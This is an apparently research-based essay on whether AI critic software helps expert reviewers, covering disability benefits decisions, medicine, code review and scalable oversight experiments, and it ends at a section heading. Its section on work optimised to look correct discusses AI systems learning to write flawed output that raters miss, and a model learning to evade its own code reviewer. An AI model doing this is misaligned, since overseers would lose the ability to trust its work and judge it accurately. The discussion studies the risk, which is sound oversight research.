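# Do AI critics improve expert reviewers? Evidence from benefits decisions, medicine and auditing

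## How an AI critic could help or harm a reviewer, and how to measure it

An AI critic is software that points out possible errors in a piece of work and leaves the decision to a trained person, called the reviewer. The work may be a ruling on a disability claim, a prescription, an X-ray, a company's accounts or another AI system's answer. Each warning is called a flag. Hospitals, benefits agencies and auditors have used such software for years, some of it much simpler than today's AI, because their staff work quickly through many files and the same mistakes recur.

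The Social Security Administration (SSA), the United States agency that decides claims for disability benefits, uses a critic called Insight to check written decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*). For example, Insight compares the age-related rule that a decision cites with the claimant's recorded date of birth. Staff at the hearings level run it on drafts before a decision goes out. Staff who handle appeals run it on decisions that judges have already issued, and then recommend what the appeals judges should do. In both settings, Insight flags problems but doesn't propose remedies.

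A drafter can correct a flagged slip immediately, but an appeals reviewer has to decide whether it matters enough to send the case back, and the claimant waits in the meantime. It also matters when during a review the reviewer sees the flag. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) distinguishes two ways of using software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The radiologist can read the film first, then look at the marks and reconsider, or can look at both together. The second way seems faster, but the marks may influence the reading from the start. A clinic that tells its radiologists to read the film first can't be sure that they do.

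AI developers also have a reason to care how well critics work, because they rely on people to judge their models' output, and this fails when the output is too hard for people to judge. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists critique, in which a model identifies possible flaws in a proposed solution, as one of these methods. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which comments on code, is an example. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also refer to covering very many outputs.

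Difficulty and volume are separate problems, and evidence from existing review systems is mostly relevant to volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Trained staff in benefits offices and hospitals, however, have long worked through many files with the help of imperfect software. Their experience is good evidence about how people behave when software flags errors. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because someone checking work beyond their own ability can't settle whether a flag is right by opening the file, as a claims examiner often can.

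### Four conditions

A critic helps if four things hold:

1. Its flags are mostly right.
2. Reviewers act on the right ones.
3. They reject the wrong ones.
4. They keep searching where the software has flagged nothing.

Precision and recall measure the software's own performance. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Designers can usually raise one if they accept less of the other. Software that flags anything faintly suspicious will miss few errors, but it will also produce many false flags (flags on correct work).

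Frequent false flags can get reviewers into the habit of overriding flags, which means deciding to leave the work unchanged despite them. Reviewers should override false flags, but the habit can spread to correct ones. This is usually called alert fatigue, a decline in attention as flags become numerous or often irrelevant. The concept is loosely defined. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a literature review, found that a significant portion of publications did not fully define "alarm fatigue", a closely related term. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two possible mechanisms. Reviewers may have too much to process, including the effort of telling useful flags from useless ones, or they may stop responding to a flag because they have seen the same one so often. Showing fewer flags would help with overload,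 while desensitisation requires not repeating the same flags.

People do not always ignore more flags when more of the flags are false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

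Whether reviewers reject wrong flags depends partly on what a flag contains. Jain and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences using ten versions of an AI assistant. They looked at the sentences where the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. People followed the assistant too readily when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped where the AI was right and did no harm where the AI was wrong.

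### When a critic catches more errors than it costs

Write *d* for the share of errors that reviewers catch unaided and *r* for the critic's recall. Let *a* be the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct, and *u* the share of unflagged errors (real errors the critic missed) that they find anyway. Reviewers with the critic catch more errors than before when

*r·a + (1 − r)·u > d*

The term *r·a* covers errors that reviewers catch through flags, and *(1 − r)·u* covers those they catch without any.

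In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 files contain an error. Unaided reviewers catch half of these errors (*d* = 0.5), or 100. A critic with a recall of 0.6 flags 120 of the 200, and reviewers correct 80% of those (*a* = 0.8), or 96. But they check less thoroughly elsewhere and find only 30% of the 80 errors the critic missed (*u* = 0.3), or 24. They catch 120 errors in total, 20 more than without the critic. The critic also wrongly flags 10% of the 800 clean files. Reviewers accept one in five of these 80 false flags, which introduces 16 new errors and reduces the net gain to 4.

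Now suppose reviewers correct only half of the flagged errors (*a* = 0.5), which yields 60 corrections. To match the 100 errors they caught unaided, they must also find 40 of the 80 unflagged errors (*u* = 0.5). If *u* is any lower, they catch fewer errors with the critic than without it. Higher recall would not change this threshold, because whenever *a* equals *d*, the inequality reduces to *u > d* for every value of *r* below 1.

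| Invented example, 1,000 files | Errors caught | New errors | Correct files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| With critic, *a* = 0.8, *u* = 0.3 | 120 | 16 | 904 |
| With critic, *a* = 0.5, *u* = 0.3 | 84 | 16 | 868 |
| Accept every flag, search no further | 120 | 80 | 840 |

The table assumes that unaided reviewers never introduce errors into a correct file, and it counts a missed error the same as a new one. Few fields would weight them equally, since a missed cancer, for example, is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. With *a* = 0.8, reviewers catch more than 100 errors as long as *u* is above 0.05. Once the 16 new errors are subtracted, the break-even point is *u* = 0.25, which is not far below the 0.3 in the example.

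How often errors occur also matters a lot. If only 20 of the 1,000 files contain an error, with *a* back at 0.8 and everything else unchanged, the critic raises 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, so its precision falls from 60% to about 11%. Reviewers catch 12 errors, compared with 10 without the critic, but introduce about 20 new ones.

Strigini and colleagues published a breast-screening version of the formula, written in terms of missed cancers, and drew two consequences that apply to any critic. First, with perfect recall the left side of the inequality is *a*, the rate at which people act correctly on right flags, so no improvement in the software can lift detection above that rate. Second, average recall is a poor guide to benefit, because the software helps more on cases that people would otherwise miss. In their illustrative numbers, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult. Readers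 miss 14% of the easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it does not. For difficult cancers the figures are 40% and 90%. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

### Two forms of overreliance

Overreliance means following the critic when it is wrong. A reviewer might accept a false flag and "correct" something that was fine, which psychologists call an error of commission. A reviewer might also take the absence of a flag as a sign that all is well and miss a real problem, which is an error of omission. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) links commission to undue compliance with warnings, and omission to undue reliance on their absence. An evaluation that records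 only what reviewers do with flags will not detect errors of omission.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both the help and the harm. They gave 120 medical students in their final two years nine simulated prescribing tasks each, with one prescribing error planted in every task. Without software, the students missed the error in 49% of tasks. When the software flagged it correctly, they missed it in 8%. In other tasks, the software did not flag the error and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. The students then missed the error in 78% of tasks and withheld the safe medicine in 64%, compared with 7% without software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was easy to access in the prescribing system.

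These results give values for the formula of about 0.51 for *d*, 0.92 for *a* and 0.22 for *u*. With those values, the students would catch more errors with the software than without it only if its recall were above roughly 41%. I would not apply that threshold to a hospital ward.

 The participants were students, and the low value of *u* comes from tasks in which a false alert was also competing for their attention.

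The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts, like novices, make both kinds of error, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. More reliable software may make omission more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well than unreliable ones, though in one study they were worse at detecting errors than in manual work even when reliability was low. So *r* and *u* can move in opposite directions, and a developer who raises recall cannot assume that the other terms of the formula will stay the same.

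These effects can have causes other than laziness. Alberdi and colleagues point out that if a critic catches most errors, an unflagged file is less likely to contain one, so a busy reviewer who searches it less is behaving reasonably. Reviewers who must limit their total number of alarms may also start to demand stronger evidence before acting on a suspected error that the software has not flagged. Dismissing false flags leaves less time for searching, so *u* can fall even among reviewers who distrust the software. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, making reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the flags should protect their own search, but it adds to the time pressure.

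### Comparing reviewers with and without a critic

An evaluator wants to compare the decisions reviewers make with the critic to those the same reviewers would have made on the same files without it. Nobody can observe both, so the evaluator can randomly assign which reviewers receive flags, or which files carry them. On average, the groups then differ only in whether they have flags.

Comparing people who choose to use a critic with people who do not gives much weaker evidence of its effect. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019), in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*, reports such a comparison from the agency's appeals office, covering about 50,000 cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for those who did not. Adjudicators returned 12.6% of the users' cases for further work and 21.5% of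 the non-users'. Because use was voluntary, these encouraging differences may not be due to Insight. Careful analysts may have been more likely to try the software, or analysts may have used it only for some kinds of case, and either would produce a gap even if Insight had no effect. The higher count of recorded errors is also ambiguous, because it rises when analysts accept false flags as well as when they find real errors.

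Comparing files with and without flags is also misleading, because the critic flags files that look wrong. We would therefore expect flagged files to contain more errors, and a higher body to reverse more of them, even if the critic is excellent. The errors the critic misses may be harder to spot. Strigini and colleagues warn that when readers do worse on cancers the software didn't mark, the marks may not have affected the readers at all, and the software and readers may simply have failed on the same difficult films.

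In the invented example, suppose that unaided reviewers catch 60% of the errors the critic would flag and 35% of those it would miss, which averages out at the original 50%. A value of *u* = 0.3 is then a fall of 5 percentage points, rather than the 20 suggested by the simple comparison with *d*. To measure the two catch rates separately, an evaluator can run the critic on the unassisted group's files and record its flags without showing them to the reviewers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) includes this method in its account of how to run such trials.

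A related check is to split results by whether the AI was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of help, which exposed people to the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. The difference alone is weak evidence for that, since accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, but people also adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

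Evaluators who randomise must choose what to randomise. Randomising individual files is convenient because each reviewer works both with and without flags. But reviewers' habits change as they use the software and carry over from one file to the next. Someone who sees flags on half of their files may never depend on them, or tire of them, as much as someone who sees them on every file. Wang and Baiocchi show that file-by-file assignment gives biased estimates when outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with such changes in behaviour.

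Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of assistance at a given moment into two parts. The immediate effect is what happens when a reviewer receives help for the first time, and the habituation effect is the further change from having received it all along. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, the benefit wears off. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out whether this is because reviewers have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, since the estimates can't distinguish the two. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between reviewers who have just lost the software and reviewers who never had it, which would show whether people's own ability has decayed. Estimating all of these effects requires assigning reviewers rather than files, so that some reviewers always have the software, some never do, and others start or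 stop at staggered times. This design gives less precise estimates from the same number of decisions.

Short trials can overstate a critic's benefit in another way. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, once raters had improved with practice, even the evidence-only assistant stopped helping, and the versions that displayed verdicts became harmful. In the formula, *d* had risen, so help that once met the threshold no longer did.

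A trial can also include a third comparison, with the AI acting alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a method for comparing human, AI-assisted and AI decisions, and applies it to a randomised trial of risk scores for judges. The scores did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also argues for testing oversight methods against deference to the model. For a critic, deference means accepting every flag and searching no further. In the invented example, deference is the worst option, with 840 correct files. But if false flags fell to 1% of clean files, deference would get 912 files right, while reviewers with *a* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3 would get only about 882 right.

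All these measurements require knowing where the errors are, but in ordinary casework nobody has a list of the errors that both critic and reviewer missed. An evaluator can have experts re-examine a random sample of finished files, including unflagged ones, or can plant errors, as Lyell and colleagues did. Planting errors makes trials shorter by making errors more common, but that also changes the reviewer's task. Strigini and colleagues note that cancers were far more common in one trial of breast-screening software than in actual screening, where the rate is below 1%, and that this may well have affected how readers performed. The evaluator also has to record what each error is, because a reviewer can reject a flawed decision for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Recchia and colleagues observe that most experiments on scalable oversight check only whether people reach the right verdict.

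## Experiments with AI critics for code, summaries and peer reviews

AI developers argue for critics on the grounds that checking a specific criticism is often easier than finding the fault yourself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in code, which takes less work to verify than to find. If this holds generally, someone who can't judge a piece of work unaided may still be able to judge a list of criticisms of it.

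*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the demanding standard that a person and an AI assistant together should do better than either would alone. It also warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to defer to the assistant every time, which would make involving them pointless.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a language model on human-written critiques and used it to help people criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Labelers (people the company pays to write and rate text) had to list as many different flaws as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were, and could click on one to adopt it.

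Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided labelers and took little extra time. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more of the serious ones. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as unaided labelers found in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. They may have searched just as much, because the model's list could already have included flaws they would have found.

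A longer list could also mean that people had accepted more false flags. To check this, the researchers had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of these summaries also judged whether each listed flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws listed by assisted labelers and 73% of those listed by unaided ones, so precision barely changed. Because the assisted lists were longer, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

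Even with help, labelers missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. The comparison doesn't separate cases where the model had pointed out the flaw from cases where it hadn't, so it can't be used to estimate *u*, the share of unflagged errors that people find anyway. It is also unclear whether final judgements improved. Labelers gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 unaided and 4.9 with critiques, but nobody knew the correct score, so the lower average may be more accurate or just harsher.

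### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters overlook bugs, they reward buggy code. The paper's critic, a model from the GPT-4 family called CriticGPT, quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

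Its training data came mostly from planted bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to the code in a ChatGPT answer, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, the original code creates a list of separate lists, and the altered code repeats a single list many times, so changing one entry changes them all. Contractors could test their bugs on a critic, and the researchers asked them to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which led to harder bugs.

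The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated how complete each critique was, whether it caught the planted bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check. The contractors agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

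Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each answer, they generated a range of candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*reward-model score + k × number of passages flagged*

A higher *k* favours longer critiques, which have better recall but worse precision. The standard version flagged about four passages per answer. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training a model, and finding out would have meant repeating data collection and training at each setting.

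CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. Contractors working alone wrote the least complete critiques but invented the fewest bugs. When they used CriticGPT, their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, and their rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was between that of contractors alone and CriticGPT alone.

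Whether this meets DeepMind's standard depends on how much false flags matter. At the same level of completeness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than the critic did alone, which is a gain if each claim takes time to check. Jain and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's fact-checking study, interpret the result less favourably, as a case in which the human-AI team could not outperform the AI alone. Contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. So they seem to have mainly removed false flags, and there is little evidence from the experiment that they found problems the critic had missed.

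The raters judged critiques, but the study didn't record whether contractors reached the right verdict on the code. Every test answer contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often a contractor with CriticGPT would reject correct code. The code was also short. McAleese and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers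 only answers the critic had objected to. Still, the critic found many errors that the first raters had missed.

### How the form of help changes overreliance

Jain and colleagues did measure final judgements. They used 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker, which searches the web, was right on 87.7% of them, and people working alone were right on 75.1%. It is hard for people to improve on an AI that is much more accurate than they are, so the researchers gave them only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those sentences, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than the AI. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the AI's judgements for the rest raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

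The researchers tested nine forms of help on these hard sentences, each with different participants. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, this evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, while the fullest forms of help, which included the AI's reasoning and verdict, raised it to about 85%. But participants given the fullest forms relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled their larger gain.

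The AI's verdict alone did not significantly mislead people, but a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did, despite several warnings that the AI could be wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", removed both the overreliance and the benefit. Participants may have ignored the arguments.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. This was more accurate than either the AI or people alone, so it meets DeepMind's standard. However, the participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and had no particular training in fact-checking. The evidence also stopped helping once people from the same pool had practised enough to reach 82.7% accuracy unaided. Professional reviewers are probably more like this practised group than the beginners,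 so the earlier gain may not carry over to them.

The study also groups together cases where the AI fact-checker calls a false sentence accurate and cases where it calls a true sentence inaccurate. A form of help could reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other without changing the reported result.

*Confirmation bias* describes two more studies of human judges, and also finds that people are hard to help when they can already see the answer of an AI they know is usually right. One of its protocols required judges to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers.

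### Peer reviewers at ICLR 2025

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, ran a much larger trial among researchers doing their usual unpaid reviewing. The AI critic commented on their reviews rather than on the papers, so reviewers in this trial were correcting their own drafts.

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in the first group, a random half in the second, and all in the third. An hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper. It checked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed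 wrong or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The comments also had to pass automated quality tests. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

The researchers selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The system posted comments on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the others were already good enough, and the comments for 829 failed the tests.

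| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' rebuttal, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% counts only reviews that received comments. Because the system left good reviews alone, comparing that figure with the control group's isn't quite a randomised comparison. Even if reviewers had updated none of the other selected reviews, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, 13 percentage points above the control group. The feedback clearly caused reviewers to revise, though they adopted only about 17.7% of the nearly 70,000 suggestions.

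The evidence that reviews got better is narrower. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the average benefit of offering suggestions must be much smaller. The test also doesn't show how much reviews improve when people revise them unprompted, as some in the control group did.

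Acceptance rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree between papers with at least one selected review and papers with none, and neither did average changes in scores. These results don't show whether the conference chose better papers, because the acceptance rate can stay the same while different papers get in. Nobody had a list of the papers that deserved acceptance, and one would be hard to draw up. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another AI conference, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions.

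The researchers designed the system to improve points that a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because to do so it had to quote a passage from the paper that proved the reviewer wrong. Most of its comments asked for more detail. So the trial is good evidence that busy experts will act on optional comments, but it provides little evidence on whether a critic helps them find errors in the work they are judging, or on what happens to the errors the critic misses.

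Critics that review the paper itself could make reviewers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a demonstration in which four people read the same AI critique of a single paper and rated that paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too few to establish an effect, but we would expect this pattern if the critique anchored the four people's judgements.

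### Code review

Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change before adding it to a shared codebase. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how a critic affects this work, and is the most informative of the experiments about errors the critic doesn't flag. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They did a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as machine-made.

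Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked unaided. ChatGPT's reviews already contained an average of 42% of these problems. If developers kept most of those, as they did with ChatGPT's comments in general, they found only about 14 to 22% of the planted problems that ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians and averages, and ChatGPT may have missed the harder problems. But a value of *u* that low would cancel the benefit of the flags.

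The developers kept about seven of ChatGPT's points per review and added nearly five of their own, but they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Together their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided developers. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly of low severity. They saved no time. Even those who received the complete list took about as long as unaided developers, because they still had to check each point against the code.

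Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish software company, compared giving developers an AI review at the start with giving them an assistant they could question when they wanted. Developers generally preferred getting the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

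Critics have improved greatly since Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4, so recall should now be much higher. False flags may also be less common than older studies suggest. In one earlier experiment, AI reviewers asked to explain and fix code seemed to reject an average of 60.7% of correct programs. Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found a rate of 20.3% under the original scoring. Many of the supposedly correct programs had real defects, and the rate fell to 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. It was 3.7% when the AI gave only a verdict. These were short programming exercises with clear requirements, which makes false flags easier to avoid than in a large codebase. Newer critics also leave open the question of how people respond to the flags, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the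 experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

AI code review has become routine. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing and 82% had themselves used AI to review code. Most said they check whether the AI's comments are valid. A quarter used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention, so they may miss problems in the parts it doesn't flag.

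OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The developers deliberately gave up some recall for better precision, since people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Write *p* for the probability that a flag is right, *S* for the cost that a right flag saves, *V* for the cost of checking it and *F* for the damage done by a false alarm. Their rule for when a flag is worth showing then amounts to

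*p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0*

which is the same as *p > (V + F)/(S + F)*. Suppose that checking a flag costs 5 minutes and a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of damage. A flag about a bug that would cost an hour is worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a flaw that would cost only 6 minutes, the chance has to be above 94%. These are invented numbers, but they show why a critic that comments on trivial matters has to be almost always right.

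Other studies of how often developers act on AI comments give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5% of those that human reviewers proposed. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often someone marked an AI comment as resolved, which ranged from 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex to 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so this measure is looser than the other two.

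A comment that developers ignore isn't necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, developers had accepted the point. In 112, they explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 they said the AI was mistaken. But developers had replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments, so their reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

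AI and human reviewers also tend to raise different points. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised about the same code changes. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. An AI critic could therefore help reviewers who keep looking for the issues they would have found anyway, but those who stop looking could miss many of them.

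Adoption rates can't settle that, because they leave out the bugs that both reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures or comparison group, and they call overreliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a broader trend that fits that worry. From early 2024 to June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their original level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. The paper suggests that people are paying less attention, though AI reviewers may also be raising points that people used to raise.

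### Work optimised to look correct

Errors in a benefits decision or a prescription usually don't depend on who will check them, but an AI system's errors may. If people rate its answers and training favours the highly rated ones, the system may learn to produce answers that look good to the raters but have flaws they tend to overlook. Saunders and colleagues give this as a main reason for building critics, but their experiment did not measure whether training has this effect.

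An invented example shows why this matters for oversight. A model makes 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often raters catch it, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. The model now makes fewer than half as many errors, but raters catch only 12 or 13 of the remaining 45, or 28%. If they assumed that they still caught 55%, they would estimate that the model makes about 23 errors, roughly half the true number. The underestimate would be worse if training also produced new errors that look right.

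A critic helps with this only if it notices what raters overlook, and the same surface features may mislead both. *Tampered ML* (2026) had leading AI models compare pairs of research plans that differed by one planted flaw. Nobody had optimised the plans to deceive a judge, but the models still missed many of the flaws. They also favoured plans that were specific, openly documented and conventional, even when those features contained the flaw.

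Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes classify a summary as flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and they saw no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. Developers train critics like CriticGPT on human ratings too, so a critic's flags can become persuasive for the wrong reasons. Planted bugs offer some protection because the rater knows about at least one real error that a good critique should mention.

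At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it has learned to evade its own checks. Authors act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by AI and 53% of its comments on human-written code. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But this comparison covers only problems that the reviewer flagged, and if the model had learned to write code that evades the reviewer, that code would draw no comments.

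In the closest experimental tests, people created the difficulty. Saunders and colleagues had labelers write misleading summaries, and McAleese and colleagues had contractors look for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. Critics helped in both cases, which is some reason for optimism. But neither experiment used work from a model that had been trained at length against the same raters. Such training can favor errors that the reviewer misses. Few errors in ordinary casework are selected this way, so catch rates measured there are likely to be too high for such a model's work.

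## Social Security disability decisions: the Insight software

SSA's disability programme is the largest adjudication system in the United States, and its staff have used the Insight critic since 2017. According to Glaze and colleagues, a successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus Medicare coverage, so a wrong decision is expensive for either the claimant or the public. Staff use the critic when they write decisions, and different staff use it again when they review those decisions on appeal.

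### From hearing to Appeals Council

State agencies make the first decision on a claim and reconsider it if the claimant objects. A claimant who still disagrees can ask for a hearing before one of roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, who considers the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The judge works through up to five questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
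2. Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment?
3. Is it as severe as one of about 200 impairments on an official list?
4. If not, could the claimant still do their previous work?
5. If not, could they do any other work?

Judges typically don't draft the decision themselves. They give instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the document and hands it back for review.

A claimant who disagrees with the outcome can ask SSA's Appeals Council to review it. An analyst in the appeals office studies the decision and recommends what to do, and an adjudicator (an appeals judge or, for simpler outcomes, an appeals officer) decides. The council can decline to review the case, issue its own decision, or send the case back to an administrative law judge (a remand). The claimant can then go to federal court. The appeals office also checks a sample of decisions that nobody has appealed.

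A remand puts the claimant back in a long queue. In January 2019, 779,069 cases were pending at the hearings level and the average wait was 532 days, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Preventing even a small share of remands, by having a critic catch mistakes in drafts, would give many people a final answer much sooner.

### What Insight checks

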